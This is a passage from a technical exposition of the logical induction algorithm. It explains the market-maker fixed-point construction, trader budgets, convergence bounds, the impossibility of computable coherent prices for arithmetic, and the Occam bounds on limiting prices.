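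The statistician Philip Dawid used the same trick against forecasters. In his construction, each event happens exactly when its forecast is below 50%, so any forecaster is badly calibrated. Vovk and colleagues answer that their method's forecasts would approach 50%, and that anyone who reads them with finite precision could not tell which side of 50% they are on. The forecasts would still be miscalibrated, but no one could profit from this using bets that vary continuously with the forecast.

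Garrabrant and colleagues mention that, instead of having to respond continuously to prices, a trader could submit a range of acceptable trades for each price, such as anything from buying one share to selling one share when the price is exactly 50 cents. Traders could also see only randomly drawn truth values instead of prices, with a sentence priced at 30 cents coming up true 30% of the time. The market needs some such restriction to have accurate beliefs about its own prices.

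### From one price to a whole list

A real order covers many sentences, and the number of shares a trader wants of one sentence can depend on the price of another. MarketMaker therefore has to find all the day's prices together. The proof that suitable prices exist uses a *price-adjustment map*, which takes a trial price list V and returns a new one:

fix(V)(φ) = max(0, min(1, V(φ) + T(V)(φ))).

Here V(φ) is the trial price of φ in dollars, and T(V)(φ) is the number of shares of φ that the firm would order if V were the day's price list. The map raises the price of shares the firm would buy, lowers the price of shares it would sell, and keeps every price between $0 and $1. Adding shares to dollars makes no economic sense, but the proof uses only the direction of each price change.

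If the firm trades in m sentences, the possible price lists form an m-dimensional cube. By Brouwer's fixed point theorem, every continuous map from such a cube to itself leaves at least one point unmoved. With a single sentence, this means that a continuous curve from the left side of a square to the right side must meet the diagonal. The price-adjustment map is continuous because the orders are, so some price list V satisfies fix(V) = V.

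At such a list, a sentence can be in only three situations. The firm may order no shares of it. The firm may want to buy, in which case its price must be $1 already, since otherwise the map would raise it. Or the firm may want to sell, and then the price must be $0. In a world W, the day's order gains the sum of

(W(φ) − V(φ)) · T(V)(φ)

over all the sentences φ, where W(φ) is 1 if φ is true in W and 0 if it is false. No term in this sum is ever positive. So at these prices the firm can't make money in any world at all.

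Prices have to be bounded, because a firm that wanted one more share at every price would otherwise push the price up forever. *Market Logic I*, a later sketch of a similar market for goods of any kind, bounds prices for the same reason.

Brouwer's theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists but gives no quick way to find it. Applying the map repeatedly may never reach it. In the market of A and B, the map turns a price of p into 1.8 − 2p, cut off at 0 and 1, and the fixed point is 60 cents. Starting from 50 cents, the map gives 80 cents, 20 cents, $1 and $0, then keeps alternating between $1 and $0.

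There may also be many fixed points. Suppose φ costs a dollars, "not φ" costs b dollars, and the only trader orders 1 − a − b shares of each. It buys both when they cost less than a dollar together and sells both when they cost more. Any two prices that add up to a dollar are a fixed point, such as 30 and 70 cents or 90 and 10. The prices add up to a dollar only because of the trader's orders, and MarketMaker would price two unrelated sentences the same way if it received the same orders.

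*Defensive forecasting for linear protocols* had also extended the 2005 rule from one number to many, but required the forecaster to choose a weighted average of the possible outcomes. For a set of related sentences, this requirement would make the prices coherent, because Gaifman's mixtures are also weighted averages, taken over consistent assignments of truth values. But MarketMaker can set each sentence's price anywhere from 0 to 1, even if the prices contradict one another.

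### A search through the fractions

Prices in LIA have to be rational numbers, but a fixed point may be irrational. For example, if the firm orders 0.5 − p² shares of φ at price p, the only price at which it orders nothing is 1/√2, which is irrational. MarketMaker therefore only approximates a fixed point. On day n, it accepts any price list at which the firm's order gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in every world.

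For example, at a price of 70 cents, the firm orders 0.01 of a share and gains 0.3 cents if φ is true. The limit is about 0.39 cents on day 8 and 0.2 cents on day 9, so 70 cents is good enough on day 8 but not on day 9. A price of 70.7 cents remains good enough until day 14.

MarketMaker finds such a list by brute force. It goes through all finite lists of sentences and fractional prices in some fixed order, calculates what the firm's order would gain for each combination of truth values, and stops at the first list that passes. The search always ends. The order gains nothing at the fixed point and its gain varies continuously with the prices, so every list close enough to the fixed point passes, including some that consist of fractions. Sentences that the firm doesn't trade get a price of zero, so only finitely many prices are nonzero on any day.

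A trader that plays alone against MarketMaker can gain at most $1/2 on day 1, $1/4 on day 2, $1/8 on day 3 and so on. Its total gain always stays below $1 in every world, so it can never exploit the market. The remaining task is to combine all the efficiently computable traders into one.

### Budgets

MarketMaker limits only the firm's total gain, so adding up all the traders' orders would not stop an individual trader from exploiting the market. If one trader made a dollar every day while another lost a dollar, the total would be zero, and the first could keep winning forever. To prevent this, losing traders must eventually run out of money.

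Budgeter takes a trader and a whole-number budget of b dollars. Each day it checks today's order against every world that is plausible given the proofs released so far. For each world, let G be the value of the trader's earlier trades and L the loss from today's order. The trader has b + G dollars left in that world, so if L is larger, the order has to be multiplied by (b + G)/L to stay within budget. Budgeter scales the order by the smallest of these factors, or leaves it unchanged if it is within budget in every plausible world. The factor depends on today's prices because L does, so Budgeter adds it to the trading strategy as another continuous formula.

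Budgeter also tracks what a trader would have been worth without any cuts. Once that value reaches −b dollars or less in some plausible world, the trader can't trade with this budget from the next day on. Budgeter therefore cuts a trader's orders under this budget on at most one day.

In this example, a trader orders one share of φ every day, the price stays at 40 cents, and the deductive process releases φ on day 5. The table gives the trader's purchases and lowest plausible net worth with budgets of $1 and $2.

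| Day | Shares bought, $1 budget | Lowest net worth, $1 budget | Shares bought, $2 budget | Lowest net worth, $2 budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −$0.40 | 1 | −$0.40 |
| 2 | 1 | −$0.80 | 1 | −$0.80 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −$1.00 | 1 | −$1.20 |
| 4 | 0 | −$1.00 | 1 | −$1.60 |
| 5 | 0 | +$1.50 | 1 | +$3.00 |
| 6 | 0 | +$1.50 | 1 | +$3.60 |

With $1, the trader runs out of money on day 3. The proof on day 5 makes its 2.5 shares worth $2.50, but the account stays closed. With $2, the trader is still trading when the proof arrives. φ is then true in every plausible world, so buying at 40 cents can't lose money and the trader can keep buying forever.

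A rise in a share's price doesn't increase how much a trader can bet until the trader sells the share, because Budgeter counts only what shares are worth in the plausible worlds.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that Budgeter keeps a trader's worth from falling below −b dollars in any plausible world, and that it changes nothing if the original trader always stays above −b dollars. Any trader that exploits the market has a limit to its possible losses, so with a large enough budget it can trade exactly as it would have without one. Nobody knows in advance how large that budget must be, so LIA has to try every budget.

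### One firm for all traders

TradingFirm needs a list of all efficient traders. No program can determine in general whether another program always finishes in polynomial time, so TradingFirm lists pairs of a program and a polynomial time limit. On day n, it runs the program for at most as many steps as the polynomial allows. If the program has produced a valid strategy by then, that strategy is the trader's order. Otherwise, the trader does nothing that day. Every pair is therefore an efficient trader, and every efficient trader appears at least once, with a limit that gives its program enough time to finish.

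Trader k starts to trade on day k, so the firm handles only finitely many traders at a time. It holds one account for each trader and each budget, and multiplies the orders of trader k's account with budget b by 2^(−k−b). The firm's whole order on day n is the sum

Σ 2^(−k−b) · (trader k's order on day n, with budget b),

over all k and b. There are infinitely many budgets, but the large ones are easy to handle. If trader k could not have lost more than $6 so far at any prices, for example, its accounts with $7, $8 and more all place the same order. Their weights add up to 2^(−k)/64, so TradingFirm can replace them all with one term.

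The weights keep the firm's possible losses finite. Trader 1's accounts can together lose at most

1/4 × $1 + 1/8 × $2 + 1/16 × $3 + … = $1.

Trader 1's accounts can lose at most $1, trader 2's at most 50 cents, trader 3's at most 25 cents, and so on, with the limit halving each time. The whole firm can therefore lose at most $2.

On day n, LIA then does the following:

1. It obtains Dₙ, the list of sentences released so far, from the deductive process.
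2. It runs the first n programs on its list, each with its timer, to obtain their strategies.
3. It applies every budget to every strategy, using Dₙ and the prices of earlier days.
4. It adds the weighted results into a single strategy.
5. It searches for prices at which this strategy gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in any world, and publishes them as the day's prices.

The algorithm uses the released proofs only in the third step. MarketMaker doesn't use them, and it limits the firm's gains under every combination of truth values, including those the proofs have already ruled out. A proof of φ therefore affects the price of φ only indirectly, by changing what traders can afford. Once a proof of φ is released, anyone who sells a share at 60 cents loses 40 cents in every plausible world, while a buyer at 60 cents risks nothing. As the sellers' accounts close one after another and the buyers' accounts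 stay open, MarketMaker has to raise the price to stop the firm from gaining.

### What wealth does

In many markets, successful traders gain influence because they have more money to bet. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) analyzes the case in which every bettor has a fixed probability for each event and bets the fraction of its wealth that makes that wealth grow fastest in the long run. The market price is then the average of the bettors' probabilities, weighted by wealth.

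If one bettor has $2 and gives an event a 70% probability, and another has $1 and gives it 40%, the price is 60 cents. After the event is decided, each bettor's wealth is multiplied by the probability that bettor gave to what happened, divided by the market's probability for it. If the event happens, they have $2.33 and $0.67, and the price of the next such event is about 63 cents. If it doesn't, they have $1.50 each, and the next price is 55 cents.

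Bayes' theorem gives the same numbers to someone who starts with a probability of 2/3 that the first bettor is right and 1/3 that the second is. Beygelzimer and colleagues also proved a guarantee that holds for any sequence of events. The market and each bettor get a score, which is the sum of the natural logarithms of 1/p, where p is the probability they gave to each outcome that occurred. Lower scores are better, and the market's score is never more than the logarithm of 1/w above a bettor's, where w is the bettor's initial share of all the money. For a bettor that starts with one hundredth of the money, this limit is about 4.6, however long the market runs.

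In LIA, by contrast, the weight of an account never changes, and a trader's orders depend on its formulas rather than its bank balance. Wealth matters only through the budget, which limits how much the trader may risk. A trader that has won a lot is allowed to place larger orders, but if its formulas stay the same, it affects the price no more than before. A trader that keeps losing is forced out one account at a time.

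Suppose that A and B bet in the same way on a long series of claims like φ, that the deductive process refutes each claim before the next one opens, and that TradingFirm gives A and B the same weight. At 60 cents, A loses 12 cents on every claim, so its account with a $1 budget runs out on the ninth claim and closes. This account carried half of A's weight, so A's orders are then half as large, and the price that balances them against B's falls from 60 to 55 cents. The price falls to 50 cents after the $2 account closes and 46 cents after the $3 account closes, and it keeps falling toward B's 40 cents. A still orders as if each claim were worth 70 cents, and B has not changed either, so the price improves only because A has less money to bet.

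The price can't fall below 40 cents without a third trader, because B buys below that price. If all the claims are false, B will start to lose money as soon as another trader pushes the price lower. LIA's list includes such a trader, since a very short program can sell every claim in the series.

### How much a trader can win

The two limits, on the firm's gains and on each account's losses, together show that LIA is a logical inductor. Choose any day and any world that is plausible on that day. Write G(k, b) for what all the trades of trader k's account with budget b are worth there, before TradingFirm applies the weight. MarketMaker ensures that the weighted sum over all accounts is below $1:

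Σ 2^(−k−b) · G(k, b) < 1.

Now single out one account. The others may have lost money, but all possible losses of the firm together come to at most $2. The chosen account's weighted gain is therefore less than 1 + 2 = 3 dollars, and dividing by its weight gives

G(k, b) < 3 · 2^(k+b).

The $3 is the sum of the limits on a winner's two sources of money. At most $2 comes from other accounts' losses, and less than $1 comes from the market maker, which loses a little on days when the orders don't quite balance.

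Suppose an efficient trader exploited the market. It would be on TradingFirm's list as some trader k, and its losses would be limited but its gains would not. TradingFirm ignores the trader's orders before day k, but finitely many trades can change the trader's net worth by only a finite amount. So some budget b would be large enough that Budgeter never interfered, and the account with that budget would copy all of the trader's orders from day k on. The account's gains would then be unlimited too. But the account can never gain more than 3 · 2^(k+b) dollars, so no efficient trader exploits the market. Garrabrant and colleagues use the same inequalities in a proof by contradiction. If any efficient trader exploited LIA's prices, TradingFirm would too, and MarketMaker makes that impossible.

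The limit is finite but can be very large. It is $12 for the first trader on the list with a $1 budget, $98,304 for the tenth trader with a $5 budget, and about 7.6 × 10³⁰ dollars for the hundredth trader with a $1 budget. A trader far down the list may therefore have to make an enormous profit before the market is certain to stop it, which also affects how long two prices can contradict each other. The order of the list is arbitrary. Moving a trader from place 100 to place 1 would still produce a logical inductor, but one that corrects the mistake that trader exploits much sooner.

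### Running time

Garrabrant and colleagues aimed for clear proofs rather than a fast program. They call the running time of logical inductors "abysmal" and don't give a formula for it. LIA's running time depends heavily on the order in which the algorithm lists the traders and the order in which it lists the fractions, and its definition doesn't specify either order.

The algorithm is slow mainly because MarketMaker and Budgeter search exhaustively. If the firm trades in just 20 sentences and prices are whole cents, there are more than 10⁴⁰ possible price lists, and MarketMaker has to try them one by one. Whole cents also soon become too coarse, because the permitted gain halves every day. Budgeter has to find the plausible world in which a trader does worst. With 100 sentences, that means checking about 10³⁰ combinations of truth values against the released proofs for every trader and budget.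 The traders' own programs, which finish in polynomial time, may account for little of the running time. For practical use, Garrabrant and colleagues suggest a limited subject, a small collection of fast traders, and an approximate method such as gradient descent in place of exhaustive search.

In the long run, the traders' time limit matters less than it might seem. *Logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes* gives a theorem about any market that polynomial-time traders can't exploit. If we keep only the prices on days 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, where the nth number is 2^(2ⁿ), and speed up the deductive process in the same way, even exponential-time traders can't exploit the resulting market. These days are so far apart that a time limit polynomial in the day's number is enough for any trader whose limit is exponential in n. The original market therefore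 already contains prices that resist the stronger traders, but reaching them takes a very long wait.

Given *any* logical inductor over a theory such as PA, no program can calculate how long a theorem's price takes to come close to $1. Suppose a program could take a sentence φ and a margin ε and output a day after which the price of φ stays above 1 − ε, provided that φ is a theorem. One could then find out whether any given φ is a theorem by running two searches side by side. One search looks for a proof of φ. The other looks for a margin ε and a day after the program's output for that margin on which the price is 1 − ε or less.

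Suppose a logical inductor came with a computable deadline for every theorem and every margin, after which the theorem's price had to stay within that margin of $1. A program could then decide whether PA proves a sentence φ by searching for a proof of φ and, at the same time, for a margin and a day on which φ's price misses its deadline. If φ is a theorem, only the first search succeeds. If it isn't, its price settles below $1, so the second search succeeds for a small enough margin. But it has been known since the 1930s that no program can decide for every sentence whether PA proves it. Programmers can therefore trade computing time against speed of learning, but they can't build a logical inductor with a computable deadline for every theorem.

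## Why the prices contradict each other on every finite day

Suppose a market prices "the 10^100th digit of π is even" at 60 cents and its negation at 60 cents too. These prices contradict each other only in the sense that they add up to $1.20, while the laws of probability require them to add up to a dollar.

Asserting both φ and not-φ is much worse than pricing them inconsistently, because in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction. From φ one can infer "φ or 2+2=5", and adding not-φ then gives 2+2=5. LIA never uses a price as a premise in a proof, so even if φ and not-φ both cost $1, the deductive process wouldn't add either one to its list of theorems because of its price.

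A set of axioms is inconsistent if it proves both φ and not-φ, and it then proves every other sentence as well. The market's prices don't affect whether a set of axioms is consistent. If PA is consistent, a process that lists its theorems stays consistent however badly the market prices them.

Contradictory prices let a trader make a guaranteed profit, as in the Dutch book argument. Here a trader who sells one share of each sentence is sure to make 20 cents. That profit, scaled to the size of the bets, can be used to measure how incoherent the prices are. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026), a paper about the probabilities that language models give, traces this measure to work by Schervish and colleagues in 2002 and 2003.

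### No program can price arithmetic coherently

On any given day, LIA prices only finitely many sentences above zero. So for all but finitely many sentences φ, shares in φ and not-φ both cost nothing, even though one of them must be worth $1. These zeros are closer to missing prices than to strong disbelief. The trading firm can't collect the free dollar, because MarketMaker has to find a proper price for any sentence the firm orders.

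A program could avoid the crudest contradictions, but LIA has no step for doing so. Such a program could find truth values for the basic sentences that appear in the released proofs, call all other basic sentences false, and work out the truth value of everything built from them with "and", "or" and "not". If it prices true sentences at $1 and false ones at $0, the prices of φ and not-φ always add up to $1, and the prices agree with every proof released so far. Averaging several such price lists gives prices between $0 and $1.

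But this list accounts for only finitely many proofs, so it will assign a price of $0 to some theorem that hasn't been proved yet. More computation can't fix this, because no program can compute a price list that is coherent relative to PA.

The proof, a simple version of one by Mercier and colleagues, turns such a price list into something known to be impossible. Suppose a program calculates a coherent price P(φ) for every sentence φ. A second program goes through all the sentences in order and decides which to keep:

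1. It starts by keeping "0=0", which costs $1.
2. For each new sentence φ, it joins everything kept so far into one long "and" sentence, c.
3. If P(c and φ) is above zero, it keeps φ. Otherwise, it keeps not-φ.

Coherence requires that P(c) = P(c and φ) + P(c and not φ). If c has a positive price, at least one of the two longer sentences must also have a positive price, so the program can always add another sentence. For example, if c costs 50 cents, "c and φ" costs 20 and "c and not φ" costs 30, the program adds φ, and the new conjunction costs 20 cents. If adding the next sentence would bring the price to zero, the program adds its negation instead, and the price stays at 20 cents.

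In this way, the program keeps either φ or not-φ for every sentence φ. The sentences it keeps never contradict PA. If they did, PA would refute some finite conjunction of them, and that conjunction would have price 0. The program also keeps every theorem of PA, because any conjunction that includes a theorem's negation is refutable and so has price 0. The kept sentences therefore form a complete and consistent extension of PA, and the program can decide whether any given sentence belongs to it.

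Kurt Gödel and J. Barkley Rosser showed in the 1930s that no program can decide, for every sentence, whether to keep it, while keeping every theorem of Peano arithmetic (PA) and no sentence that PA refutes. Suppose such a program exists, and let ρ be a sentence that amounts to "the program does not keep ρ". The program decides whether to keep ρ after finitely many steps, so PA can prove what the decision is. If the program keeps ρ, PA proves that it does and so refutes ρ, but the program never keeps a refutable sentence. If it doesn't keep ρ, PA proves this too, which makes ρ a theorem, but the program keeps every theorem.

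The procedure needs one change if a program can only approximate the prices, because the program might never be able to confirm that a price is exactly zero. Mercier and colleagues check "c and φ" and "c and not φ" in parallel and keep whichever is first shown to have a positive price.

In their conclusion, they also explain more briefly that a function that gives every theorem a probability of 1 must be able to tell which sentences are theorems, which no program can do. This explanation is slightly incomplete, because a price list that puts every sentence at $1 gives the theorems the right price without identifying them, and even a coherent list may put some independent sentences at $1. The longer argument is necessary because it also uses the prices of refutable sentences and the rule for adding prices.

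A program calculates every market's price lists, so the result applies to all logical inductors over PA, on every day. The errors on any given day affect infinitely many sentences, because a program could store corrections for any finite number. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, gives the general reason: the tree of logical implications grows too large for anything to hold, so computable beliefs about logic must leave something out.

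Some weaker theories can avoid this problem. Mojżesz Presburger showed in 1929 that a program can decide the truth of every sentence about the whole numbers that uses addition but not multiplication. Such a program can price the true sentences at $1 and the false ones at $0. But a theory limited to addition can't describe arbitrary programs, and logical induction is intended in large part for reasoning about long-running programs.

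### How close a program can get to coherence

Even if no program can calculate coherent prices for arithmetic, one can still ask how far a program's prices are from coherent. Mercier and colleagues take up this question from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who wanted an inductive logic to have both a language rich enough for science and probabilities that people could work out. Putnam thought of such a logic as the design for a learning machine.

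The Gaifman condition makes coherent probabilities for arithmetic match arithmetical truth, which no formula of arithmetic can define. Many inductive logics assume that every possible world contains the same objects and that each object has a name. Mercier and colleagues show that dropping the Gaifman condition isn't enough under this assumption, because the usual laws of probability already imply it. They therefore define their probabilities by what PA can prove instead of by what is true in such worlds, which gives the notion of coherence used for logical inductors.

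A program can compute coherent probabilities in the limit if it may revise its answers. The construction goes through the sentences in order and accepts each one unless PA, together with the sentences already accepted, refutes it. The program can't confirm by searching that no refutation exists, but it can accept a sentence provisionally, keep searching, and redo its later choices if it finds a refutation. It revises each choice only finitely many times, so each answer eventually stops changing.

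This gives every sentence a probability of 0 or 1. Conditioning on evidence can't change such probabilities, so they are useless for learning. Mercier and colleagues fix this by taking a weighted average of several completions that begin with different claims about the world. For example, a completion that begins with "the first ball is white" might have a weight of 70%, and one that begins with the opposite claim a weight of 30%. The average is still coherent, and observations can change it.

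They also prove that no program can compute estimates that only ever rise toward coherent probabilities. Such estimates would be useful because each one would be a guaranteed minimum. But if φ has a probability of at least 30% and not-φ has one of at least 60%, then the probability of φ must be between 30% and 40%, and this range narrows to a single value as both minimums rise. A program could then approximate every probability as closely as one likes, which the previous argument rules out. Estimates that only ever fall are impossible for the same reason.

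Mercier and colleagues conclude that probabilities a program can reach only in the limit are useless to finite beings. No one knows at any stage how close the current estimate is, or whether it is too high or too low. They contrast this with large-sample statistics, where scientists trust a result about the limit only if they know that the error shrinks reasonably fast.

The criticism applies to the limiting prices of a logical inductor, which are coherent and have exactly this status, but less clearly to the daily prices. Mercier and colleagues end by asking for a computable probability function that learns logically, and suggest starting with "impossible worlds", sets of sentences that need not be consistent. They don't mention logical induction, but it is an obvious candidate. A program calculates each day's prices, the plausible worlds used to value the traders' shares may be mathematically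 impossible, and the criterion restricts the prices long before they reach their limit. Logical induction doesn't provide a known rate of improvement, which they also find lacking in the limiting probabilities.

### How much the criterion tolerates

A market can still be a logical inductor if its prices on one day are completely wrong. On day 23, for example, every sentence could cost $1, including "1+1=3" and "φ and not φ". Traders may consult these prices later, but that doesn't make the market exploitable. Suppose a trader exploits the altered market using, among other things, the prices of day 23. If that day's prices have a finite description, as LIA's do, a second trader can have them built into its program and place the same orders in the original market from day 24 on. It would then exploit the original market too. The same argument works in reverse, so altering the prices of day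 23 can neither create nor remove a way to exploit the market.

The criterion therefore permits violations of *Cromwell's rule*, which forbids probabilities of 0 and 1 for anything that logic doesn't settle. Bayesians have a strong reason to follow the rule, because Bayes' theorem can never move a probability away from 0 or 1. A market can recover from such prices because it doesn't have to use Bayes' theorem to get each day's prices from the previous day's. Garrabrant and colleagues say that a logical inductor may occasionally become completely certain that Euclid's fifth postulate follows from the first four, but that it always corrects such errors.

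Garrabrant and colleagues give an example of incoherent prices that involves conditional probability. The probability of φ given ψ is normally the probability of "φ and ψ" divided by that of ψ. Suppose the market needs more than 17 days to learn how "and" works for these two sentences, and on day 17 it prices "φ and ψ" at 12 cents and ψ at 1 cent. The probability of φ given ψ is then 1,200%. They cap conditional probabilities at 100%, and admit that the example doesn't inspire confidence.

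This error guarantees a trader less profit than the two prices of 60 cents do. A trader who buys ψ for 1 cent and sells "φ and ψ" for 12 cents is guaranteed 11 cents, compared with 20 cents on the pair about the digit of π. The figure looks far more absurd because dividing by a very low price turns a moderate error into an enormous percentage.

The criterion allows the market to repeat either error every day for the first 10^100 days. It doesn't allow the same error on every thousandth day forever, because a trader could trade only on those days and make an unlimited profit. How long a contradiction can last depends on the particular algorithm.

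### How long φ and not-φ can cost too much

Garrabrant and colleagues leave questions about the speed of convergence open, but their lemmas about LIA are enough to derive a limit for a simple case. Let a and b be the prices of φ and not-φ in dollars, and consider a trader that each day sells

min(1, max(0, 10·(a + b − 1.10)))

shares of each. It sells nothing when the pair costs $1.10 or less, and a full share of each when the pair costs $1.20 or more. In between, it sells a fraction, so that its order never jumps. It pays out $1 per pair in every plausible world, so it never loses money, and it gains more than 20 cents on any day when the pair costs more than $1.20.

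This trader is easy to compute, so it has some place k on TradingFirm's list. Since it never loses, Budgeter never cuts its orders, even with a budget of $1. The limit on winnings from LIA's construction says that this account can gain less than 3·2^(k+1) dollars. Dividing by 20 cents gives the number of days, from day k on, when the pair can cost more than $1.20. There are fewer than

3·2^(k+1) / 0.20 = 15·2^(k+1)

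of them. That is 960 days if the trader is fifth on the list, and about 31 million if it is twentieth. Before day k, the trader isn't active and the argument says nothing.

Place 20 is optimistically early. If the list orders programs by length, a 100-bit program comes around place 10^30 or later. The limit on the number of bad days then has more than 10^29 digits.

The count also doesn't say *when* the bad days occur. They could be spread out, with the last one trillions of years after the first. But a bolder trader gives a much better answer. Suppose it uses the same formula but multiplies its order by 2ⁿ on day n. Writing down 2ⁿ takes only about n binary digits, so the trader is still efficient, and the larger orders carry no extra risk because the two shares cancel out. If its place on the list is j, its account with a $1 budget can gain less than 3·2^(j+1) dollars in total. If the pair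 cost more than $1.20 on day j + 5, the trader would gain more than

0.20 · 2^(j+5) = 6.4 · 2^j dollars

on that day alone, which is already above its limit of 6·2^j. The same holds for every later day. So from day j + 5 on, φ and not-φ never again cost more than $1.20 together. For a trader in place 21, this means from day 26 on.

A trader that buys both shares gives a similar deadline for pairs that cost less than 80 cents. A smaller margin makes little difference. For an error of one cent, the deadline is day j + 10, where j is now the place on the list of a trader that looks for errors of that size. A program can calculate the deadline for any given φ by finding the right trader on the list.

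Some prices still contradict each other every day, because each deadline applies to only one sentence, and on any day the traders for infinitely many sentences haven't started yet.

### When only a long proof reveals the conflict

These deadlines come early because every plausible world obeys the rule for "not" from the first day. Other conflicts stay hidden until someone finds a proof. Suppose φ and ψ are claims about slow programs, the two claims can't both be true, and the shortest proof of this has a billion characters. If the deductive process releases theorems in order of proof length, it releases this one on day one billion.

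Suppose each claim costs 60 cents. A trader that sells one share of each receives $1.20, but until there is a proof that the claims contradict each other, there are plausible worlds in which both are true and the trader owes $2. Each pair puts 80 cents at risk, so an account with a $1 budget can sell only one and a quarter pairs before it closes. The trader would need a budget of about $800 million to sell one pair a day until the proof arrives. LIA also includes an account with that budget, but it divides that account's orders by more than 2^800,000,000.

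A trader can instead have the proof's release date built into its program and sell nothing until then. From that day on it risks nothing and can place orders of 2ⁿ shares, so the earlier argument applies again. If the trader is jth on the list, the two claims can't cost more than $1.20 together once the proof is out and day j + 5 has arrived. The market may correct the prices much earlier if the two claims belong to a pattern it has learned, but this argument guarantees nothing before the proof is out.

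The same reasoning covers the price of a single theorem. Given a theorem, a program can run the deductive process until the theorem appears, then calculate a day after which LIA keeps its price above, say, 99 cents. But if the sentence isn't a theorem, the program may search forever. No program can give every sentence, theorem or not, a deadline that is correct whenever the sentence is a theorem, because such a program would reveal which sentences are theorems. Garrabrant and colleagues prove this for every logical inductor over a theory like PA.

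The impossibility of computable coherent prices also implies that no program can name, for every sentence and margin, a day after which the sentence's price stays within that margin of its limit. With such a program, one could compute every limiting price to any accuracy by looking up prices after those days. The limiting prices are coherent, so the procedure that keeps a conjunction with a positive price would again produce a complete and consistent extension of PA, which no program can do.

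Such a day exists for any one sentence and margin, and a program could have it built in, but no single program can find it for every sentence and margin.

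## Why the prices settle down, and what they settle on

In a logical inductor, the price of every sentence approaches a fixed value, its *limiting price*. If the price of φ kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents, the careful trader who never holds more than one share would gain at least 20 cents per swing forever. That trader's program needs only the two figures, without any forecast of when the price will turn or any information about φ.

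Any price that never settles must keep crossing some gap in this way, though the gap may be much narrower. For every gap, there is an efficient trader with the right buying and selling prices built in, and a logical inductor must ensure that none of these traders can exploit it.

The full proof by Garrabrant and colleagues adds two refinements, because a trader's orders may not jump and its possible losses must stay bounded. For a gap from 40 to 60 cents, their trader orders

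(1 − h)·B − h·S

shares, where h is the number of shares it already holds. B rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as the price falls from 45 to 40 cents, and S rises from 0 to 1 as the price climbs from 55 to 60. At 42.5 cents, a trader with no shares buys half a share, and if the price stays there it buys another quarter the next day. The factors 1 − h and h keep its holdings between zero and one share.

This trader buys only below 45 cents and sells only above 55, so every trade is at least 5 cents better than one at 50 cents. Once it has traded v shares in total, counting purchases and sales, its net worth in every world is at least

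0.05·v − 0.50 dollars.

Each time the price falls to 40 cents, the trader buys until it holds a full share, and each time the price rises to 60 cents, it sells everything it holds. The total number of shares traded, v, therefore grows by at least one with each crossing. If the crossings never stopped, the trader's gains would grow without limit, though it could never lose more than 50 cents.

For LIA, the limit on each account's winnings also limits the number of crossings. If this trader is twentieth on TradingFirm's list, its account with a $1 budget can gain less than 3·2²¹ dollars, or about $6.3 million, so the price can cross the gap at most about 126 million times from day 20 on. A program can calculate this maximum for any sentence and any gap, but it can't calculate the day of the last crossing. With φ and not-φ, a trader could force an early deadline by doubling its orders every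 day, because the two shares cancelled out. Here the trader may lose money on any share it holds, so it can't keep increasing its orders.

### Three trades that make the limit coherent

Once prices settle, any incoherence in the limit becomes a mistake that repeats every day in the same direction. By Gaifman's theorem, the limiting prices are coherent if

- every theorem settles at $1,
- every refutable sentence settles at $0,
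- "φ or ψ" settles at the sum of the prices of φ and ψ whenever the theory proves that φ and ψ aren't both true.

Suppose the price of a theorem settles at 97 cents. A trader can wait until the released sentences make the theorem true in every plausible world and its price stays below 98 cents, and then buy one share every day. Each purchase gains at least 2 cents in every plausible world. If the price of a refutable sentence settles at 3 cents, a trader can wait in the same way and then sell one share every day.

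For the last condition, suppose φ settles at 30 cents, ψ at 40 and "φ or ψ" at 75. A trader sells one share of "φ or ψ" and buys one each of φ and ψ, which leaves it with about 5 cents. If one of the two sentences is true, it collects a dollar and owes a dollar. If neither is, it collects and owes nothing. If "φ or ψ" settles at 65 cents, the trader buys "φ or ψ" and sells φ and ψ, but only after the released sentences have ruled out worlds where φ and ψ are both true, because in such a world it would collect $1 and owe $2.

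For any particular mistake there is a day from which these trades are safe, and some trader has that day built in.

Coherence is demanding because of its requirement on independent sentences. A simple program can price everything at zero and raise a sentence to $1 when its proof appears. In the limit, it prices all theorems and refutable sentences correctly, but an independent sentence and its negation both stay at zero. Logical induction was not the first method to have a coherent limit, since Demski's 2012 method also has one.

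The limiting prices are coherent, so they define a probability distribution over the complete, consistent extensions of the theory. A sentence's limiting price is the total probability of the extensions in which it is true. No program can compute this distribution for a theory like PA, but the market's daily price for each sentence converges to that sentence's limiting price.

### How far independent sentences stay from 0 and 1

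The limiting price of an independent sentence φ is strictly between $0 and $1. It can't be $0 because a trader with a dollar to spend could buy one share of φ when the price falls below 50 cents, another below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on. After ten purchases the trader has spent less than a dollar and holds ten shares. If the price went to zero, the number of shares would grow without limit, which counts as exploitation because the theory never refutes φ. A trader who sells shares in the same way as the price approaches $1 shows that the limit can't be $1 either.

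This guarantee covers single sentences, but a theory may have infinitely many axioms, as does Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice (ZFC), the usual foundation for mathematics. A logical inductor over pure logic can have a symbol "∈" in its language with no axioms about it. If the limit treated the axioms of ZFC like separate coin tosses, the first 20 would all hold with a probability of about one in a million, and the whole list with probability zero. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the limit instead gives a positive probability to all the sentences on a list being true together, as long as a program can write down the list and the list is consistent with the inductor's own theory.

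They also relate the minimum price of a sentence to its complexity. Let κ(φ) be the length of the shortest string of bits that makes some fixed general-purpose computer print φ. There is then a constant C above zero such that, for every sentence φ that the theory doesn't refute,

limiting price of φ ≥ C · 2^(−κ(φ)).

Unprovable sentences stay at least as far below $1. These are the *Occam bounds*, after the principle that simpler hypotheses deserve more credence.

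The bound holds because a trader can set aside 2^(−κ(φ)) dollars for each sentence φ, and these allowances total at most $1. If an unrefuted sentence were priced at a thousandth of its allowance, the allowance would buy 1,000 shares. Without a constant C, some sentences would be priced at arbitrarily small fractions of their allowances, so traders could have unlimited plausible gains while risking a fixed sum.

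The bound is informative about the whole collection of sentences but gives little information about any one of them. Twenty extra bits lower the guaranteed minimum by a factor of about a million, and C depends on both the market and the choice of computer.

### Predicting a sequence of bits

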